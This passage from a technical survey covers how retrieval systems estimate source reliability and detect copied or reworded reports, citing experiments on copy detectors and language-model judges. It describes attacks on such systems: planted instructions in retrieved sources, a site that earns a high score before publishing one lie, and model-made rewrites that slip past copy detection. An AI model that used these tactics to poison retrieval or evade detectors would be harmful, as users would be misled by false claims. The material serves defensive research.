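The gains are large, but the majority baselines were weak. Five of the seven sources for each question had the right answer, so a vote among separate answers should have done well, but none of the baselines kept the passages apart as RobustRAG does. The filtered summary probably did badly because it started from the ordinary summary, which instructions planted in one source had often corrupted, and a filter cannot restore true claims that are missing from its draft. Four of the correct sources were also paraphrases of one reference text, so the high scores for agreement came largely from copies. TTS cost about 7 cents per question.

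In another test, Jiang and colleagues added four sources that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring rewarded these sources and ranked the source with planted instructions above the truthful ones. TTS scored the four near zero and kept the correct ranking.

### When most sources share the same errors

Both methods can still give an honest source a low score. Suppose five sources answer ten checking queries. Four take their answers from one agency, which is wrong on four of the ten. The fifth does its own research and is right every time. The agency's answers win every vote, so the four sources that use them get an estimated reliability of 100%, when their true reliability is 60%. The fifth source gets 60%, when its true reliability is 100%. Repeating the estimation with the new weights doesn't correct this, because the same answers win.

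Weighting is then worse than an equal vote. If only the honest source and one follower answer a later question, an equal vote produces a tie, which at least reveals the conflict, while a weighted vote gives the follower's answer with high confidence.

TTS also has this problem, because a shared falsehood can be statistically informative. Suppose five of seven sources support 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, and the other two do the reverse. If half of the claims are true, the formula gives the five unreliable sources an average score of 0.11, above the threshold of 0.06 used in the experiments, and the two reliable sources an average of −0.21. The assumption that the other sources are informative on average rules out this case, but a live system can't check that assumption from agreement alone. Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources say A and one says B, the pattern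 of agreement gives no reason to favour B, and they suggest adding outside information about reputation.

An operator can get that information by checking some answers by hand. In the agency example, checking a few of the four disputed answers would expose the error, just as Gandhi's birthplace separated Sources 2 and 3. This brings back some of the manual work that RA-RAG was meant to avoid, but the operator can limit it to questions on which sources disagree. Grouping copies before estimating reliability also helps, because the agency's four followers then count as one source.

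### Short records and a single lie

Even when answers are scored correctly, it takes many of them to estimate a source's accuracy well. For a source that is right 90% of the time, an estimate from 120 answers has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The average source in Waguih and Berti-Équille's biographical data made only 14 claims, which gives a standard error of 8 points at the same accuracy. Estimates within one standard error of 90% then produce log-odds weights anywhere from 1.5 to 3.9. A new website, like the one for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, has no record, so the operator has to choose a default weight for it.

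Someone could exploit a long track record by filling a website with facts copied from an encyclopedia, waiting until it has a high score, and then publishing one lie. Suppose the site was right on all 120 checking queries and the system caps estimated accuracy at 99%. The site's log-odds weight is then 4.60, enough to outvote eleven sources that are each right 60% of the time. If a later check includes the lie, the site's accuracy falls to 120 out of 121, or 99.2%, which is still above the cap, so its weight does not change.

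The estimate of p is an average over the checking queries, but the liar chooses which question to lie about. A company may likewise be accurate about everything except the safety of its own product. Jiang and colleagues' strongest guarantee under a fixed threshold covers only sources that misreport at least a minimum share of claims, so it doesn't cover a source that lies once. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source could suddenly spread falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account, and propose updating the estimates continuously, which would catch many false posts sooner than a single one.

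A lower cap limits the damage. At 99%, it takes four sources that are right 80% of the time to outvote the site on a yes-or-no question, but with a cap of 90% it takes only two. A cap doesn't help if no other source covers the question, because the site's answer then wins with any positive weight. So a system that requires corroboration must still require a second origin, however good the first one's record is.

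## Finding copied and syndicated text

On May 15, 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a 56-page summer supplement called "Heat Index", and the Chicago Sun-Times ran it three days later. Only five of the 15 books on its summer reading list exist, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The list credited Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams* and Percival Everett with *The Rainmakers*, but neither book exists. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* traced the supplement to King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. A freelance writer had used AI to research it and had not checked the results, according to Bauder's *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (2025).

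A program that counts newspapers would find that two well-known papers, in different cities and with different owners, recommended *Tidewater Dreams*, but neither newsroom had reviewed the list. The program could not have identified the section as syndicated from its cover, which carried the Sun-Times name and no syndication label, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out. The number of copies is also uncertain. King Features said that only these two papers had used the supplement, according to Bauder, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) quotes the company as saying "a handful".

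Copies of a false claim can also be cited as evidence for the original. In February 2012 a student in London edited Wikipedia's article on the toaster to say that his friend Alan MacMasters had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* recounts how the Daily Mirror, more than a dozen books and a Scottish government website then repeated the claim. A year later the student created a Wikipedia article about the supposed inventor, kept adding false details, and cited the publications that had picked them up. By 2022 the article had plenty of references, all of which traced back to the student. The hoax was exposed that year after a 15-year-old noticed that the inventor's photograph looked edited.

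Both cases would pass a rule that requires two sources. To apply the rule properly, a program has to work out which texts copy others. It can do this by looking for shared mistakes or shared wording.

### The same mistakes

Teachers who suspect two pupils of copying compare their wrong answers, because pupils who both know the material will give the same right ones. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) express this reasoning as a formula in *Data Fusion*, using a model they first published in 2009.

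Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, every question has ten possible wrong answers, and a source that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other. The table compares how likely each outcome is for one question.

| Outcome | Independent sources | One copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161 | 40 |
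| Different values | 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

In the copying column, the first term of each sum is the chance that the source copied the value, multiplied by the chance that the original was right (or wrong). The second term covers the 20% of values that the source found independently.

A shared error is therefore about 40 times more likely if one source copied the other than if they are independent, while a shared truth is only 1.2 times more likely. It takes about 20 shared truths to provide as much evidence of copying as one shared error. The ratio for a shared error is lower when the sources are inaccurate, because they make the same mistake by chance more often. If both are right only 40% of the time, it falls to about 14.

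Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 changed one value.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
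| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Giving each source an equal vote produces wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 3 and 4 share two truths and three errors, so with the ratios above, the evidence for copying is 1.2² × 40³, or about 90,000 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three truths and differ twice, which gives 1.2³ × 0.2², or 0.07, so they are probably independent. Dong and colleagues use somewhat different settings and calculate a 92% probability that these two sources are independent.

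The program doesn't throw out a copier altogether, because a copier may also have some information of its own. It counts each vote in proportion to the chance that the source found the value independently:

vote = product over earlier sources of (1 − copying rate × probability of copying)

If the program is nearly certain about the copying, Source 3 gets a full vote, Source 4 gets 0.2, and Source 5, which could have copied from either, gets 0.04. For DeWitt, Wisconsin then loses to Microsoft Research by 1.24 votes to 2, and Halevy's entry changes the same way. For Carey, BEA still beats UC Irvine by 1.24 to 1. UC Irvine, Source 1's answer, wins only after the program also weights sources by accuracy, because Source 1 has the best record on the other four researchers.

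All this assumes that the errors among the shared values have been identified, and they usually haven't. Dong and colleagues therefore repeat copy detection in every round of the usual truth discovery loop. They stress that the program must allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copiers wins the first vote, its errors look true, and the group no longer looks suspicious. The agency with four followers in the previous section won its votes this way.

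They tried the method on 24,364 listings of book authors from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Giving every store an equal vote found the right author list for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, copy detection alone raised it further, to 83%, and the two together raised it to 87%. Among 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, a version that also allowed for similar spellings found 508 that were probably dependent. Being copied often was not a sign of accuracy, since an equal vote among just the ten most copied stores was right for only 58% of the books.

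The combined method took about three minutes because it compares every pair of sources, while the vote took a fifth of a second. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) made copy detection 100 to 1,000 times faster. Their program indexes the values that sources share and starts with those that give the strongest evidence about copying, so it can decide early whether many pairs involve copying.

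The more serious problem for retrieval is that the method needs many answers from each source. Ten passages about one question usually contain one relevant value each, and two sources that agree on a single value could be copies or could both be right. An operator would have to compare the sources on many other questions beforehand, as RA-RAG does to estimate reliability, but a new website has no earlier answers to compare.

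The method also fails on copies of a good source. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that when the original has hardly any errors, its copiers have hardly any to share. A site that copies an encyclopedia faithfully will therefore look independent of it, and when the encyclopedia is wrong, the two will count as two sources for the same error.

Sources can also share an error without copying each other. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Two of them reported that he died in 1982, because both had misread a sentence about his father. Their agreement was weak evidence even though neither program had copied the other. Similarly, a RAG system that uses one language model to read every passage may misread several of them in the same way.

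### The same words

The Heat Index supplement is a much easier case for a program that compares text, because both newspapers printed the same pages. The usual technique breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. With five-word shingles, "Marta Lind founded Calder Optical Instruments in Leeds" yields "Marta Lind founded Calder Optical", "Lind founded Calder Optical Instruments" and so on. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is

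number of shingles in both / number of distinct shingles in either

Changing one word in the middle of a 400-word article replaces five of its 396 shingles. The two versions then share 391 of their 401 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.98. The changed word could be the year Lind founded the company, so two copies this similar can still contradict each other. If someone changes every fifth word, the versions share no shingles and the similarity is zero.

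Ten retrieved documents form only 45 pairs, so a program can compute each pair's similarity directly. A collection of 200,000 articles has 20 billion pairs and needs a faster method. MinHash uses a function to turn every shingle into an effectively random number, then keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each distinct shingle in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums match exactly when the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both texts, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 64 different functions, and if 48 of the minimums match, it estimates the similarity at 0.75. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts articles into bins by parts of these lists of numbers and compares only articles that share a bin.

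Metales and colleagues used this technique to measure how much ordinary news is copied. They compared the first 2,000 characters of 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The detector linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6, which for texts of equal length means that they share at least three-quarters of their shingles.

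Comparing the articles' openings linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy in another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies would have been outside the sample. The share changed little when full texts were compared instead (19.4%) or when the threshold was moved to 0.5 (19.9%) or 0.7 (17.4%). The articles formed 12,243 copy groups. Most covered only two outlets, but 835 covered six or more, and a system that counted outlets would wrongly treat each of these as strong corroboration.

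The links came from several kinds of arrangement. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs:

| Relationship | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Titles of one owner sharing an article | 40 |
| Licensed content from elsewhere, such as a column | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

All 27 errors came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links in this sample from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven correct links. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent.

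The Heat Index supplement belongs in the third row. Neither a list of news agencies nor a register of newspaper owners would have caught it, so it helps that the detector doesn't need them.

The program should compare shingles from the full documents rather than from the retrieved passages. A RAG system usually cuts documents into passages, and the search may return the second paragraph of a story from one site and the fifth from another. These passages have no shingles in common even if the articles are identical.

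### Rewritten copies

Client newspapers often trim agency stories. Metales and colleagues imitated this by removing the place line, the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text from each of 200 articles. The detector still linked 92% of the trimmed versions to their originals.

They then asked phi4 to rewrite the same 200 articles as a different newspaper would report the story, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. The typical similarity was 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.6. The detector also linked none of the 200 rewrites by Llama 3.2 or the 200 by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 is a small model, so an attacker needs very little computing power to evade the detector this way.

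A rewrite keeps the names and numbers, though, while a reporter who covers the event separately usually brings new ones, such as another witness or a different figure. Metales and colleagues built a test on this difference. A program extracts the set E of named entities (people, organizations, places, dates, amounts and so on) and quotations from the opening of each article. The novelty of a later report r relative to an earlier one o is

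novelty = number of items in E(r) that are not in E(o) / number of items in E(r)

The program treats a later report as a copy if its novelty, the share of its names and numbers that do not appear in the earlier article, is below 0.4. A report with ten names and numbers, eight of them from the earlier article, has a novelty of 0.2 and counts as a copy. If only four of the ten came from the earlier article, its novelty would be 0.6 and it would count as a separate report.

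The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's. An attacker who knows about the test can ask the model to add a few invented names, places and quotes, which lowered the detection rate for phi4 to 74%.

Two of the researchers separately labelled 250 pairs of articles to find out whether the test mistakes independent reporting for copying. The articles in each pair appeared to cover the same event but were chosen to share little wording. The researchers agreed on 225 pairs. The test wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs as a copy, but it identified only 11 (17%) of the 63 pairs that came from the same source, such as two papers' own versions of one press release.

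These natural derivatives matter more in everyday use than the attacker's rewrites. A journalist who works from a press release adds a local name or a figure from an earlier story, and the result looks independent by this measure. Typical novelty was 0.57 for the same-source pairs and 0.68 for the independent ones, too close for any threshold to separate them well. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of the derivatives and wrongly flag five independent pairs instead of one.

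Plain word overlap did better here than the entity test. Jaccard similarity ranked a randomly chosen derivative report as a likelier copy than a randomly chosen independent one about 90% of the time, because some journalists keep whole passages of the original. The entity test did so 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All these pairs had a similarity below 0.2, so the usual threshold of 0.6 would miss every derivative. A lower threshold might catch many of them, but Metales and colleagues did not test one in the full system.

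The entity test outperformed existing tools at detecting model-made rewrites in only one of two comparisons. TF-IDF, an old method that compares texts by their rarer words, and the best of the embedding models, which compare texts by meaning, both separated the rewrites from the 100 independent pairs about as well as the entity test did. When the researchers set each method to flag 5% of a rougher comparison set, the entity test caught 91% of the rewrites, compared with 64% for TF-IDF and 75% for the best embedding model.

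The test also ignores what an article says about the entities it names. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same entities, so a program that keeps only one report per group could discard the denial. To avoid this, the program should compare claims first and group copies only among passages that agree.

### One missed copy is enough

A detector that catches 92% of copies sounds good enough for a rule that requires two sources. But the attacker needs only one miss. If ten copies follow an original and the detector links nine of them, the tenth looks like a new source, and the false claim has its two sources. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one among ten copies is

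1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

The chance that the detector misses at least one copy is 81% with 20 copies and 98% with 50, so every extra copy helps the attacker. To keep that chance below 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of copies.

Metales and colleagues saw this in a simulation of a gate that decides which claims a model should accept as it keeps learning from the news. The stream had true claims, each with one to three independent reports, and 171 lies, each with an original report and ten copies. They drew the detector's decisions at random, using the measured rates. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two copy groups let in 57% of the copied lies, as the formula predicts, and all of the reworded ones.

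A language model judge worked better than counting, provided the program removed the copies first. The table shows the percentage of copied lies each judge accepted in the simulation when given up to ten reports of a claim, and when given only the earliest report from each group.

| Judge | All reports | One per group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 |
| phi4 | 57 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 |
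| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 |

Removing copies lowered the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it tends to accept a claim supported by a single report, as the earlier experiment with these judges showed, and removing copies can't change that.

The text detector made no difference for reworded lies because it linked none of them. The entity test reduced the share that phi4 accepted from 67% to 41%. This gain was modest even though the test catches 91% of rewrites, because the chance of missing at least one in ten is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 0.61. Most lies therefore still reached the judge with at least two apparent sources.

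The assumption that misses are independent was too pessimistic here. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten versions of each of 20 articles and ran the entity test on every set. They linked a version if it matched the original or any version already linked.

| Rewrites | Copies missed | Sets with at least one miss | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6% | 15% | 46% |
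| With invented details | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The misses were concentrated in a few sets. Whether a rewrite escapes detection seems to depend mostly on the original article, so if one version of a story is caught, the others probably will be too. When the researchers put these patterns into the simulation, phi4's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 20% for plain rewrites and from 59% to 40% for rewrites with invented details.

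This is less reassuring than it looks. Twenty sets from one model are a small sample, as Metales and colleagues acknowledge. And if rewrites of some articles evade the detector more easily than others, an attacker can run the detector privately, try several articles, and publish only the one whose rewrites get through. The average over randomly chosen articles would then underestimate the risk.

### Results on real articles

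In the last experiment, the detectors ran on 15,084 real news articles, with no simulated decisions. Metales and colleagues inserted each claim as a sentence after the article's first line. They put the copied lies in real reprints and the reworded ones in the sets of phi4 rewrites. The judge saw only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted.

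| Method | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| phi4, one per group | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2, one per group | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| Two groups, no judge | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 |

The researchers warn that their figures for copied lies are partly circular. They found real articles with at least ten reprints by using the same text detector they were testing. This nearly guaranteed that the detector would link these copies, and it linked 99.9% of them, compared with 92% of the reprints the researchers had edited themselves. More than 9% of copied lies will probably get past phi4, though how many more is hard to say. The simulation's 33% may be too high because it assumed that misses were independent.

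The columns for reworded lies don't have this problem, because the team generated the rewrites without using the detectors. But these results may still be too high, because every report of a claim contained the same inserted names, which makes the articles more similar on the entity test. The test linked 98.9% of the plain rewrites, up from 94% when the same sets had no inserted sentence. Independent reports were merged in only 12 of 1,038 groups, even though they also shared the inserted names. The same 20 sets of rewrites carried all the lies, so the thousands of linked copies amount to far fewer separate tests.

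Even so, a drop from 67% to 14% is large, and the text detector alone produced none of it. The improvement also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 10 points for Llama 3.2 and 2.4 points for phi4. Llama 3.2 responds strongly to the number of reports, so it stopped accepting some true stories when the program removed copies of them.

The rule in the last row uses no judge, and it did about as well as phi4 on plain rewrites. But it depends entirely on the detector, and it let in nearly half of the lies once the rewriter invented details. It also let in nearly every lie from colluding sources, where there are no copies to find.

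### Evidence outside the text

Metales and colleagues suggest adding clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, who owns the outlet, when each article appeared, and shared errors. They did not test any of these, but each would catch copies that the text tests miss. A newspaper that completely rewrites an agency story may still credit the agency in its last line. If someone reworded the King Features list until no shingle survived, it would still recommend ten books that don't exist, and two honest reviewers would not invent the same ten independently. A program could detect this error by looking up the titles in a library catalogue.

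Publication dates would have been the best clue that the story of Alan MacMasters inventing the toaster in 1893 was false. The books and newspapers that named him probably described him in their own words, so a text detector might have linked few of them, and the error they shared looked true to anyone who trusted the references. But no source from before February 2012 mentioned him. A program that sorted the sources by date could have found this gap of more than a century and traced the story to a single edit. The gap alone would not have proved the story false, because a real inventor whom historians had only just rediscovered would leave the same one.

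## How much several reports from one origin are worth

A program that finds a copy group usually counts it as one source. This is right for verbatim copies, which add no evidence, but two reports can share an origin without being copies. Suppose a fire chief tells a press conference that 40 people escaped from a burning building, and two reporters each write down the number. If one mishears "40" as "14", the other's article may reveal the mistake, so the second article adds some evidence. It adds less than an article by someone who counted the people separately, because if the chief is wrong, both reporters are wrong too.

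Whether reports share an origin also depends on the claim. The two reporters are separate witnesses to the chief saying "40", but the claim that 40 people escaped rests on the chief alone. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) therefore assign origins separately for each claim.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose k reports each estimate a quantity, such as the number of people who escaped. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

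v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of n independent estimates would have an error variance of v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.26 | 1.25 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.33 | 1.25 |

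Ten reports from one origin with a correlation ρ of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent reports, and adding more from that origin can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 3.3. An eleventh report from the same origin adds only 0.05, while one from a separate origin adds 1.

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only some of the error. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, models each report as the truth plus an error made at the origin and an error made by the person reporting it. If the two kinds of error have variances σ² and ν², then

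ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

More reporters average out the mishearing and miscopying, but the chief's own error stays in every report.

The formula is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution, all reports are equally accurate, and every pair has the same correlation. Real groups of articles rarely meet these conditions, since two newspapers with one owner are probably more closely related than two rivals. An operator also can't estimate the correlation between errors from how often two sources agree, since two accurate sources agree most of the time because both are right.

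### Voices without evidence

Bara's title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. An epistemic Sybil is a report that adds a voice without adding evidence. If Θ is the unknown truth, R the reports a system already has and Z a new report, then Z is an epistemic Sybil when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. By this definition, a report with new wording, a new author and a new argument can still be a Sybil. The definition also depends on what the system has already read, so a rewritten press release is evidence unless the system has seen the original, in which case it is a Sybil.

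A related result limits what all the reports from one origin can contribute together. If every report in a set Y comes only from evidence E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

A thousand articles based only on one press release can't contain more information about the truth than the release does. But a language model that rewrites the release may add information by correcting it from its own training.

Bara also proves that reports alone can't always show whether they have a common origin. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time, and both say yes to a question with even prior odds. If the second copied the first, the probability of yes is 70%. If they answered independently, it is 84.5%. A program that reads only the text must give the same answer in both cases because the text is identical, and no single answer is within 7 percentage points of both probabilities.

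The program needs outside information about where the reports came from and how strongly their errors are related. A list of origins provides only the first. Two datasets with no records in common may still sample the same unusual population, and their errors will be correlated. Sources may also misstate their origins, and they have a reason to if a system gives more weight to sources that look independent.

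### Several readers of one document

An AI system can also create dependence between reports. Some systems send the same retrieved pages to several agents (model instances that work on parts of a task) and combine their answers. If five agents read the same false page and agree, their five reports still come from one origin.

Bara measured this effect with a small model that read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave figures for three divisions, two of them indirectly, and the model had to work out the total. The memos were also somewhat wrong about the true revenue. A program combined the model's estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

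When the program treated the estimates as independent, a range based on one reading contained the true revenue for 94% of the 300 companies. With 32 readings of the same memo, this fell to 26.3%, because the program made the range much narrower although the average was hardly more accurate. The drop came from rereading one memo, since 16 readings of one memo gave 40%, while one reading of each of 16 separate memos gave 92.7%.

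Correcting for the shared memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. The remaining gap arose because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Its reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72, which raises the overall ρ from 0.33 to 0.81. 32 readings are then worth 1.2 independent ones by the formula above, instead of 2.8. Also correcting for these repeated mistakes brought the figure to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this second correction after the first fell short, but estimated its settings from separate memos. The experiment used one small model and one kind of document, so the correlation of 0.72 may not apply elsewhere.

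Using different models for the readings may help less than an operator would expect. Shao and colleagues cite research finding that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies.

### What counting each source once costs

A common remedy for dependence between reports is to count each source once. Shao and colleagues measured what is lost by doing this when the reports are only partly dependent. In their test, two sources each issue three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each source forms its own reading of the fact, which may be wrong, and each of its reports has some chance of reversing that reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time.

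The test varies how much of the error occurs at the source, which changes δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. When δ is 0, both sources always read the fact correctly and every error is in the reports, so the three reports from a source err independently. When δ is 1, the reports never alter the source's reading, so they are copies. The test also includes δ values of 0.3 and 0.6.

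All these chances are in the prompt, so Bayes' rule gives an exact probability for each of the 2,976 cases. One report multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source multiply them by 6.40 if they are independent, by 2.87 if δ is 0.3, and by 1.86 if they are copies. Starting from even odds, the resulting probabilities are 86.5%, 74% and 65%, respectively.

The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports are worth. It also shows the error of three simple rules that a program can apply without a language model, measured as the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the exact one.

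| δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Cost of using the earliest report | Cost of using the source's majority | Cost of counting every report in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0296 |

The effective-number formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle rows, slightly too much, because these are yes-or-no reports and not numerical estimates.

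Two of the rules count each source once, one using its earliest report as its vote and the other using the majority of its reports. When a source's reports split two to one, the exact calculation values them as one report for the majority side. The earliest report is on the minority side a third of the time, so the majority is the better choice in every row except the last, where reports from one source never disagree. The earliest-report rule also lets whoever publishes first decide the source's vote, while the majority rule lets anyone who can add reports to a group outvote the original.

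Partial credit does worse than these rules if the discount is badly wrong. Shao and colleagues also tried a fixed discount that valued three agreeing reports at 0.6 of a single report. Its loss was 0.0418 when the reports were independent and 0.0043 when they were copies, and it did worse than the majority rule at every level.

### When the instruction helps a model

Shao and colleagues then gave the cases to language models, with and without an instruction that for each source they should "use only its earliest original report and count it once". The table shows the models' average squared error, again measured against the exact probability.

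| δ | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, instructed | Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 5.5, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | about 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact probability almost every time. With it, they matched the earliest-report rule in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Following the instruction meant discarding four of the six independent reports.

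Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, treating three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction helped when the reports were strongly dependent. When they were weakly dependent, the instruction made its answers worse, because Haiku then discounted the reports by more than it had been overcounting them.

A model can also improve without following the instruction. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed close to the starting probability, as if it had hardly used the reports. With independent reports, the instruction lowered Luna's error from 0.0789 to 0.0648, even though Luna gave the rule's answer in only 1 of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. The instruction had no clear effect on Luna at the other levels of dependence. Whether a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor test of whether to use the instruction.

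A gentler note did less harm. It told the models that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid overcounting and undercounting. With this note, no model's average error rose by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. Counting once beat the note in only three of the 16 combinations of model and dependence level, two of them for Haiku with strong dependence.

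The leading models' near-perfect scores depended on having figures for how dependent the reports were. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a description in words, at one of four levels. Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both models when they had the figures. A retrieval system has no such figures for most web pages, so its operator can't assume that even a leading model will weigh dependent reports correctly.

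An operator can test the instruction without knowing how dependent the reports are on one another, by asking the model for probabilities on questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues recommend using the instruction only if the improvement is clearly larger than a margin set to justify the extra text.

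### Presenting the reports to the model

Models can take origins into account when the prompt states them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on scenarios in which messengers pass on observations. Repeating a message changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points. Adding a second messenger changed them by 5.7 points if that messenger relayed the same observation, and by 58.7 points if the observation was a separate one. These effects are in the right order, unlike the repetition effects in experiments that did not state where each report came from.

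This sensitivity doesn't carry over reliably to other prompts. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points in that comparison, but by less than one point in another that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. Adding a rule for weighing evidence made two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models rely much more on track records, but had almost no such effect on a 9-billion-parameter one.

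The way a prompt divides text into records also affects the model's answer. Liu and colleagues kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only the number of records. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. Merging four sources' texts into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effects were smaller when both layouts had the same number of slots and the same length. In another test, with invented product campaigns, splitting a campaign's text raised support in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral 7B.

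Liu and colleagues recommend keeping one record per origin, removing duplicates but retaining complementary details. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that uses a simpler version. A model reads each item separately and names its source family. A program then keeps one item per family and combines the evidence with Bayes' rule. If two pages quote different parts of the same report, this avoids counting the report twice but loses any details found only on the discarded page.

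### Choosing how much credit to give

Bara distinguishes cases in which the reports are known to be independent, known to be dependent, or of unknown dependence. Combined with the costs above, this suggests a rule:

- Give full credit to reports whose authors gathered their information separately, such as a reporter who counted the people leaving the building and a hospital that kept its own list. Different websites or different wording are not enough.
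- Give partial credit if the authors each worked directly from the same origin and past questions with known answers provide an estimate of ρ. If the estimate is a range, use the high end.
- Count the group once if its members are copies or rewrites, or if nobody knows how they are related.

When the level of dependence is unknown, counting the majority of a source's reports once is safer than counting every report. Across the four levels of dependence, the largest loss is 0.0188 under the majority rule and 0.0296 under full counting. These figures are for three reports per source. With more copies, full counting becomes even more overconfident, while the majority rule still counts a set of identical copies as one report.

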